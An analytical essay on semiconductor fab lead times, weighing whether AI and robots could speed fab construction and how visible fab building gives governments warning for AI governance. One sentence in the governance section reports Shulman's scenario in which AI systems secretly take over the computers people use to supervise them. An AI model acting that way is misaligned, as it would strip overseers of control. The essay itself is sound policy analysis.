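The engineer gives four reasons. ASML depends on specialised suppliers that can't expand quickly. Raising the yield of a leading-edge process requires real wafers and has historically taken one to two years. Concrete, equipment tests and cleanrooms have minimum waiting times. Construction takes 18 to 38 months, and better planning might save only three to six of them.

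The engineer thinks robots would add little because specialised machines already do nearly all the work in a fab except maintenance and repair. A robot that mistook one seal for a similar one could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 percent. Human technicians are also fairly quick to train. Introductory courses take eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes two years.

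The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks but much less sure what the AI could do, and calls the growth estimate a guess. The engineer assumes that growth would be 20 to 30 percent faster, rather than calculating this from the four reasons, and applies the same increase to capacity for all kinds of chips, which grows by 7 percent a year. An AI model did much of the research and drafting, which the engineer then checked.

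### How well the reasons hold up

The 14 percent starting point looks low. ASML's plans would increase the number of installed EUV machines by about 25 percent a year through 2028. Epoch AI's estimates of 3- to 5-nanometre wafer output imply growth of about 60 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, although they count wafers produced rather than capacity and leave out 7-nanometre fabs. If ASML carries out its plans, ordinary demand will have sped up growth by more than the engineer expects AI and robots together to do.

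The shortage of EUV machines is still a good reason to expect slow growth at first. The engineer once mistakes ASML's yearly output for its quarterly output, and correcting this strengthens the argument.

Chip engineers know most about yield, and they point out that a fab's sensors often don't record the signal that would reveal the cause of a defect, so no amount of analysis can find it. Takeoff modellers tend to overlook this. A change at step 50 may also cause a fault at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. AI would therefore very probably still need test wafers, but it might need fewer rounds of them than people do, and it could also design better sensors.

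Waiting for concrete to cure and cleanroom dust to clear is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could greatly shorten fab construction, since builders could keep both waits short. Chip engineers would reconsider if AI found a way to make concrete reach full strength in hours, but concrete takes up so little of the schedule that this would hardly change the estimated build time.

AI that only plans the work could plausibly save three to six months in Taiwan. That estimate looks low for the United States, where builders could save about 19 months by matching Taiwanese practice.

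The conclusion about robots is the least well supported, because the engineer considers them mainly as technicians in finished fabs. Robots could also build fabs day and night and, more importantly, expand the plants of ASML and its suppliers. The engineer doesn't estimate how much either would help.

The engineer also names several developments that would be grounds for a change of mind. Besides fast-hardening concrete, they include:

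- simulations that accurately predict yield without physical wafers;
- an increase in ASML's output from 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years;
- a new kind of lithography that toolmakers could quickly produce in quantity;
- examples from other industries, such as aerospace or drugs, in which automation removed the need for physical trials.

ASML is looking into raising its output to about 110 machines a year by 2028. That increase, made with human workers, would take it a third of the way from 65 machines a year to 200.

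### Shulman's case for rapid expansion

Carl Shulman, who proposed converting car factories to make robots, is much more optimistic. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin asked him whether the years it takes to build fabs could hold back an economy run by AI.

Shulman answered that ASML and TSMC expand far more slowly than they could because they might not find buyers for the extra output. He argued that this risk would mostly disappear if AI were earning enormous returns. He also said some makers of complex products have grown by 30 or 50 percent a year for many years.

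Events since then support Shulman's view of demand. He noted that in 2023 TSMC got 6 percent of its revenue from AI chips and expected a share in the teens within five years, which he thought was too low. By the third quarter of 2026, 3-nanometre chips brought in a third of TSMC's wafer revenue. If AI data centres' share of that revenue matched their share of the output, a little under 60 percent, they accounted for almost 20 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue through this process alone.

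In April 2026 Wei gave the long lead times as the main reason TSMC was raising capital spending to $56 billion, the top of its planned range, according to UDN, a Taiwanese news site. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that pressure from American customers led TSMC to bring forward its second Arizona fab.

Shulman's other arguments are about how the work is done. Toolmakers and chipmakers struggle to grow quickly because they lack trained people, and AI could give every worker the skills of the best engineer. AI experts who understood every technology in the supply chain would also find many improvements. Suppliers that now stop at night could work around the clock, so a workshop that runs 40 hours a week could in principle run for 168, about four times as long, without buying more machines. This wouldn't help with equipment that already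 runs day and night, as most fab tools do. Finally, companies could choose designs that are quick to build, even if they are less efficient over ten years.

Shulman's short answer doesn't estimate how long a fab would take. Strong demand and more skilled workers would mainly let companies build more fabs at once, while night work and simpler designs would do more to make each fab open sooner. Growth of 30 to 50 percent a year means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years, which is about twice as fast as the Samsung engineer expects but slower than the yearly doubling that Davidson's model gives for full automation.

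### How capable the AI is and how soon it matters

Shulman thinks many objectors are picturing a weaker AI than the one under discussion. He told 80,000 Hours that several economists had dismissed explosive growth but turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many human jobs. Some later changed their minds. This is his account of private conversations, so it is weak evidence about economists in general.

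According to Shulman, the most common objection from economists is the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, their products get cheaper and the slower industries make up more of the economy. Farming, for example, shrank from most of the economy to a small part of it, partly because it became so productive. If AI made everything except fabs easy to expand, fabs could be the slow industry that limits growth. Shulman replies that AI able to learn every human job would speed up the slow industries too. His reply addresses labour shortages but not the time a wafer spends in the fab, which would remain even if AI did all the work.

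People in the chip industry often answer a different question from the one modellers ask. When TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in April 2026 that there were "no shortcuts", he was answering an analyst's question about competition from Terafab and Intel, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／談Terafab與英特爾競爭 魏哲家2關鍵字回應*. He was talking about rivals with human workers, not superhuman AI.

The Samsung engineer does consider a specific, very capable AI. If that AI can only do office work, the small estimate is reasonable for the first few years. But the engineer judges robots partly by the unreliability of current AI models, which is the substitution Shulman objects to.

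Both sides can also be right about different years. The engineer asks about the next decade but gives an estimate for only two to three years. In Taiwan, a fab takes 31 months to reach volume production, so most of the capacity that opens in those years will come from projects already under way when the AI arrives. If capacity grew by 17.5 percent a year for three years and then doubled every year for seven, the engineer's estimate would be correct, yet capacity would be about 200 times as large after ten years. At a steady 14 percent a year, it would be less than four times as large. The seven years of doubling are only an illustration, but a slow start doesn't rule them out.

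### Growth and lead time

The Samsung engineer estimates how fast capacity grows, while the dispute is often about how long one fab takes. The earlier growth equation, g = a × e^(−gL), shows how different these are. Growth of 14 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate g of 0.131. With a lead time L of 31 months, or 2.58 years, the order rate is

a = 0.131 × e^(0.131 × 2.58) ≈ 0.18

In other words, companies order new capacity equal to about 18 percent of what exists each year. Changing the orders or the lead time gives:

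| Yearly orders, as a share of existing capacity | Lead time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 31 months | 14% |
| 18% | 13 months | 17% |
| 18% | 7 months | 18% |
| 18% | None | 20% |
| 37% | 31 months | 24% |
| 55% | 31 months | 31% |

We would therefore expect growth in the engineer's range of 16.8 to 18.2 percent if AI cut the lead time to between 13 and 7 months and companies ordered no more fabs than they do now. With the same orders, growth would reach only 20 percent even if fabs could be built instantly. Tripling the orders would more than double the growth rate, even if no fab opened sooner.

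The growth rate therefore does not show whether fabs must take years to build or could open in months.

### Today's technology or a redesigned one

Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, said in September 2026 that AI is already good at programming and well suited to circuit design, where the inputs and outputs are clear. But when TSMC develops a process such as A14, some problems exist because current materials or equipment can't do what the engineers want. He said AI may suggest a direction but can't overcome such a limit by itself, according to UDN's *米玉傑：AI像「三歲超人」 再強也不能取代人做最後決定*. He also said that many problems at the leading edge appear only after a company has committed itself to a technology, as UDN reported from the same event.

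Mii was describing current AI, and UDN's *台積電米玉傑形容AI像3歲超人 能力強大但不知會造成什麼傷害* reports that he joked about not being very good at using it. He also said TSMC is cautious about using AI with sensitive research data because it worries about leaks. An AI without access to a chipmaker's records would have to rediscover much of what the company's engineers already know.

Optimists expect AI to replace the materials and equipment that cause bottlenecks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people have predicted one bottleneck after another for data centres, and that companies have found alternatives. When the grid couldn't supply enough power, for example, they installed gas turbines on site. He asked whether chipmakers could get round a shortage of EUV machines in a similar way.

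Dylan Patel was doubtful in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Power, data centres and chip packaging are much simpler than chipmaking, and companies can expand them faster. Amazon, for example, has built data centres in as little as eight months. Patel also thinks AI companies have little capacity left to take over from phones and computers. These are good reasons to expect a slower solution, but they don't rule out an alternative.

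A redesign would also take time to develop. Suppose that AI needs 24 months to develop a simpler process, and that a fab for it takes 12 months to build. The builder waits for the new process before starting, and each new wave of fabs starts when the last one opens:

| | First wave opens | Second wave opens | Third wave opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current technology | Month 31 | Month 62 | Month 93 |
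| Simpler process | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 60 |

The redesign delays the first wave by five months and brings the third forward by almost three years. So an engineer thinking about the next fab and a modeller thinking about the next decade could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. Nobody knows what the real figures would be. A company could also build conventional fabs while it waited for the redesign, if it could get enough tools for both.

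### Expertise and imagination

Experts in an industry sometimes mistake current practice for a physical limit, as many did with wafer cycle times before Trecenti. Outsiders can overlook a problem, such as a defect that no sensor detects, because they have never had to deal with it.

The chip industry's clearest recent mistakes have been about demand. Dylan Patel says clients often tell him his forecasts are too high, then accept that he was right and object to the next year's. He told Dwarkesh Patel that only one client ever calls his numbers too low. Even he underestimated how soon ASML might expand.

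Caution also compounds along the supply chain. Suppose an AI company needs 100 units of capacity, and each of four successive suppliers, such as Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss, prepares for 10 percent less than its customer asks for. Zeiss then prepares for only 66 units (100 × 0.9^4). Dylan Patel says that in some cases companies prepare for only half of what their customers ask for. If all four did so, Zeiss would prepare for six units. An expert at the far end of the chain might then mistake a lack of orders for a limit on how fast production can grow.

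Lack of imagination has probably caused more error in forecasts of growth rates than lack of expertise. But lack of expertise may be the bigger problem in estimating how long a single fab takes, because modellers often choose a lead time without examining the equipment installation, test wafers and production ramp that follow construction.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) offers a way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Epoch AI argues that researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but seldom about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes defining a technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, then estimating the time or resources the AI would need to build the technology. Epoch AI doesn't discuss fabs in the essay, but it considers comparisons with fruit flies, like Forethought's,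 weak evidence on their own.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of its method, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system. He found that the system could double in weeks with abundant robot labour. A fab would be a harder case, because a solar panel is much simpler than an EUV machine and needs no year-long ramp. Neither the Samsung engineer nor Shulman completes the three steps. The engineer specifies the AI but guesses the result, while Shulman describes ways to speed up the work without estimating how much time they would save.

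Some people doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology in this way. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, but it admits that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that a rocket could work, not when someone would build one, and timing is the main question for fabs.

Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first estimating what a billion AIs only as good as the best human experts could do. If they could build a fab in six months, smarter AIs presumably could too. If they couldn't, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the estimate would show what had held the expert-level AIs back, perhaps a lack of EUV mirrors or the number of test wafers needed to raise the yield. Chip engineers and modellers could then argue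 about that step.

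## Fab lead times as a limit on AI growth and a window for governance

Slow fab construction would limit how fast AI could grow, and it might also give governments time to respond. The argument has five steps:

1. More AI requires more chips.
2. More chips eventually require new fabs.
3. New fabs take years to build.
4. Outsiders can see a fab going up long before it makes any chips.
5. Governments therefore get an early warning and a place to intervene.

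This builds on a common idea in AI policy. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, researchers from OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that chips are physical objects that people can count, track and inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips and measure how much computing the chips do, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Watching fabs would let governments act before the chips are made.

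### Growth without new fabs

The argument is weakest at the beginning, because better software gets more AI out of existing chips. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman notes that a software improvement helps every installed processor, while a hardware improvement applies only to new ones. Software that made chips ten times as useful would help as much as having ten times as many chips. At Davidson's growth rate of 22 percent a year, chip production would take more than ten years to grow tenfold.

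Researchers may need extra chips to find such improvements, since they test new algorithms by training models. But they could take many of those chips from other uses. Suppose a fifth of the world's AI chips are used for research and the rest to serve customers. Moving all of them to research would give researchers five times as much computing power within days, though the chips' owners would lose the revenue from those customers. Even well-tuned AI workloads typically use only 35 to 50 percent of a chip's rated speed, so better programming might double that, giving researchers ten times their original computing power without any new chips.

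Chipmakers could also give AI a larger share of their wafers, which leaves room for roughly one and a half more doublings in 2026. Forethought expects anyone trying to speed up AI to use the options with the shortest delays first. A government that monitored only fabs could therefore miss the fastest part of a takeoff.

It might also be the wrong government. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would most likely happen first in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also depended on better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have more influence. Once growth depended on building fabs and robots, China and the Gulf states might become heavily involved because of their strong industries and looser regulation.

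### How soon a limit on fabs would take effect

Long lead times also delay the effect of any restriction. Suppose fab capacity is growing by 25 percent a year and governments ban new construction but let companies finish the fabs they have started. On the Taiwanese schedule, fabs would keep opening for another 25 months, and capacity would end up 59 percent higher.

Stopping tool deliveries would work sooner, but fabs that already had their tools would still open over the following year, raising capacity by about 25 percent. Limiting how many wafers existing fabs could make into AI chips would take effect in about half a year, once the wafers already in production were finished.

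Only a limit on wafers would affect the output of existing fabs. If those fabs make half as many AI chips a year as companies have already installed, the number installed will double in two years without any new fabs.

### What outsiders can see

The next table shows roughly when the main signs of a new fab appear. It uses the schedules for Taiwan and the United States, and assumes that EUV machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver and are among the first tools to arrive.

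| Sign | Months before volume production, Taiwan | Months before, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permit applications | Up to 31 | Up to 50 |
| Orders for EUV machines | 24–30 | 24–30 |
| Start of construction | 25 | 36 |
| First tools arrive | 12 | 12 |

Permits are often the earliest public sign of a planned fab. Terafab's plans, for example, appeared in county permit records. But companies can apply for permits years before they are sure they want to build, so an application is weak evidence that a fab will open.

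Orders for EUV machines are more informative, because they indicate how many leading-edge wafers a company plans to make. Outsiders usually see only ASML's total sales. US-led export controls already cover these machines, as Ansari notes, so governments could require more detail.

Fab construction is hard to hide. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Intel's description of work on Fab 42 in Arizona. The company used the largest land-based crane in the world, which arrived in about 250 truckloads, and removed 875,000 cubic yards of earth. Analysts could easily spot a project like that in satellite images, but they couldn't tell from the images when it would produce chips. Intel, for example, stopped work on Fab 42 in January 2014 after about $1 billion of construction.

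A fab also needs a large power connection, which the local utility has to plan. Gwern gives 55 to 65 megawatts for one older fab. Once a fab was built, its electricity use would help show whether it was running, but not which chips it was making. Ansari mentions work by Barnett and colleagues on using electricity consumption to check that fabs have shut down.

Refits are much less visible than new construction. When Micron bought a finished fab in Taiwan, it didn't need to lay foundations or bring in giant cranes. Switching production from phone chips to AI chips requires no building work, so outsiders could learn of it only from the chipmaker's records or its customers.

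Even when fab construction is in plain sight, people may not treat it as a warning or act on it. Governments often subsidise fabs, and would probably welcome more of them during an AI boom. Shulman describes a scenario in which AI systems have secretly taken over the computers that people use to supervise them, and people go on building fabs and robots because everything seems to be going well.

### How much warning remains if fabs go up faster

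If AI and robots shorten lead times, governments will have less time between seeing a fab and having to deal with its chips. The last two rows below assume that every stage shrinks in the same proportion from the Taiwanese schedule:

| Lead time | Warning from start of construction | Warning from arrival of first tools |
|---|---|---|
| 50 months (United States today) | 36 months | 12 months |
| 31 months (Taiwan today) | 25 months | 12 months |
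| 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Packaging the chips and installing them in data centres would add a few months to each figure.

Whether this is enough depends on what a government wants to do. The simplest measure is on-site inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres, much as they visited nuclear sites under the START treaties, to count chips and look for signs of tampering. This needs no new technology, but countries would first have to agree to let the inspectors in.

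Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme would require engineers to build verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

The slowest option is to make chips that measure their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In one design, the added circuits would be 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, which is at most half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 processor. Nobody has shown a working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its calculations,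 but engineers designed them to find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

Fab lead times are already too short for this last option. If a government started developing self-measuring chips when a Taiwanese chipmaker broke ground on a fab, the fab would open three and a half to six years before the new chips were widespread. Cutting the fab's lead time to six months would widen that gap by only 20 months.

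Shorter lead times matter more for measures that take one or two years to set up. An inspection agreement that took 18 months would be ready seven months before a fab built at today's Taiwanese pace opened. It would be eight months late for a fab with a 12-month lead time and 13 months late for one with a six-month lead time.

One advantage of rapid growth for governments is that new chips soon outnumber old ones. If every new chip measured its own use and the number of chips doubled each year, only one in 16 would lack this feature after four years. If the number doubled every six months, that would take two years. But better software could make the remaining old chips more dangerous.

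### Why preparation matters

These figures support Shulman's view that governments should prepare in advance. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he says AI could come to dominate military power within a single election cycle. He wants countries to make commitments before then and build the institutions and technical skills to keep them.

Shulman gives the example of the Netherlands. ASML's machines make the Dutch essential to AI, but American companies develop the leading models. He thinks Dutch politicians should ask now for assurances, perhaps in treaties, that their country will share the benefits, and should develop enough expertise of their own to check that the United States keeps its promises.

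The Netherlands has this influence only as long as chipmakers depend on EUV machines. If AI designed a replacement that other countries could make, the Dutch would lose much of their bargaining power. Ansari similarly warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated in a few companies long enough for anyone to develop the more advanced controls. Shulman describes an extreme case in which a compact set of machines could rebuild a whole industry without today's supply chains, though he calls this a very demanding technology.

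### Gwern's older case for controlling fabs

Gwern proposed fabs as a point of control before the current AI boom. He compared the chip industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers feeding into a few fabs at the centre, whose chips go into many different products. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chipmaking at the time. Twenty companies could make chips on the old 130-nanometre process, but only five could on the 22- or 20-nanometre one.

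Gwern argues that even if regulation drove chipmaking into smaller, scattered fabs, it would achieve the regulators' goal of slowing progress, because losing the cost advantage of large fabs would make chips more expensive. No small fab yet makes leading-edge chips in volume, which supports his argument.

His argument applies less well to today's AI, because he was considering how to delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, which would need enormous computing power. He expected AI designed from scratch to depend more on software and mathematical insight, so slowing hardware would make that kind of AI more likely to arrive before emulation. A government that feared AI itself would get less protection from limiting fabs.

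Gwern claims only that the policy might be feasible, not that it would be a good idea. More expensive chips would hurt poorer countries in particular, and he points out that slower economic growth causes deaths.

### Would building more fabs now make a takeoff safer?

Limiting fabs could change how suddenly AI improves. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that could run far more powerful AI than current software allows. When someone develops the missing software, it can spread to all those chips almost at once.

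In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that developing advanced AI soon might be safer, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. After reports in 2024 that he wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chipmaking, critics replied that his fabs would create the overhang he had warned about. They also argued that owners who had spent so much would make whatever chips sold best, not only chips for current kinds of AI, and that larger orders would help toolmakers reduce costs for every other chipmaker.

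Supporters thought more fabs would make AI progress more gradual. If companies used each new batch of chips immediately, they would see what slightly more powerful AI could do and could fix problems as they appeared. In this view, the danger is that chips become cheap and plentiful while few people develop AI. For example, if governments capped the size of training runs for ten years, anyone who broke the cap could jump far ahead of everyone else.

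An example shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and can either build fabs quickly, so that the number doubles every year, or slowly, so that it doubles in three years:

| Year | Chips with fast building | Chips with slow building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 | 20 million | 13 million |
| 2 | 40 million | 16 million |
| 3 | 80 million | 20 million |

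If a software breakthrough comes in year 3 either way, fast building gives the new AI four times as many chips from the first day. Having those chips already in use does little to limit the jump, because their owners can quickly switch them to the new software. Fast building makes the jump smaller only if the extra chips bring the breakthrough forward by more than two years, to a time when there are fewer than 20 million chips. The world would also have over two years less to prepare.

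Supporters have the better case if AI keeps improving mainly through larger training runs, because each increase in computing power then brings a limited improvement that people can study. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, which fits that pattern. If a new algorithm could suddenly make every chip a hundred times as useful, the critics are more persuasive.

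Spare fab capacity raises a similar problem. If chipmakers already had empty fab shells, governments would have only 12 months' warning before a new fab opened, starting when the first tools arrived. If chipmakers had also stockpiled the tools, a government monitoring ports and orders would see nothing unusual.

### Proposals to monitor or limit chip production

Recent proposals to slow AI development often begin by tracking finished chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could continue safely. The coalition would track AI chips to check compliance. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine a chip register with licences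 and limits on how many calculations each chip could do.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would build on existing chip export controls. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate AI at home.

Leading-edge fabs could make all these schemes easier to run by registering every AI chip before it left the factory, so inspectors wouldn't have to search for new chips later. To check the register, inspectors could compare it with the number of wafers the fab had processed and its usual yield. But if the yield was uncertain by five percentage points, a fab that made a million chips a year at a 50 percent yield could hide about 100,000.

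Closing fabs would go much further. Governments would find it much harder to agree on than a register, because the same companies and supply chains provide chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. Barnett and colleagues have at least considered how to verify a shutdown, in their work on monitoring electricity.

Shulman would prefer an international deal on the pace of AI, and told 80,000 Hours that it would matter most around the time AI fully automates AI research. At that point, having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. A ban on new fabs couldn't provide that time, because the ban would take about two years to reduce the supply of chips, so the deal would have to cover how companies used the chips they already had.

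Shulman didn't sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training large AI models. One of his objections was that countries outside the pause would gain influence, especially because the letter didn't cover building chip industries or data centres. Such a pause would also create an overhang of computing power. If a company's computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, the pace Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the company would have 48 percent more when training resumed.
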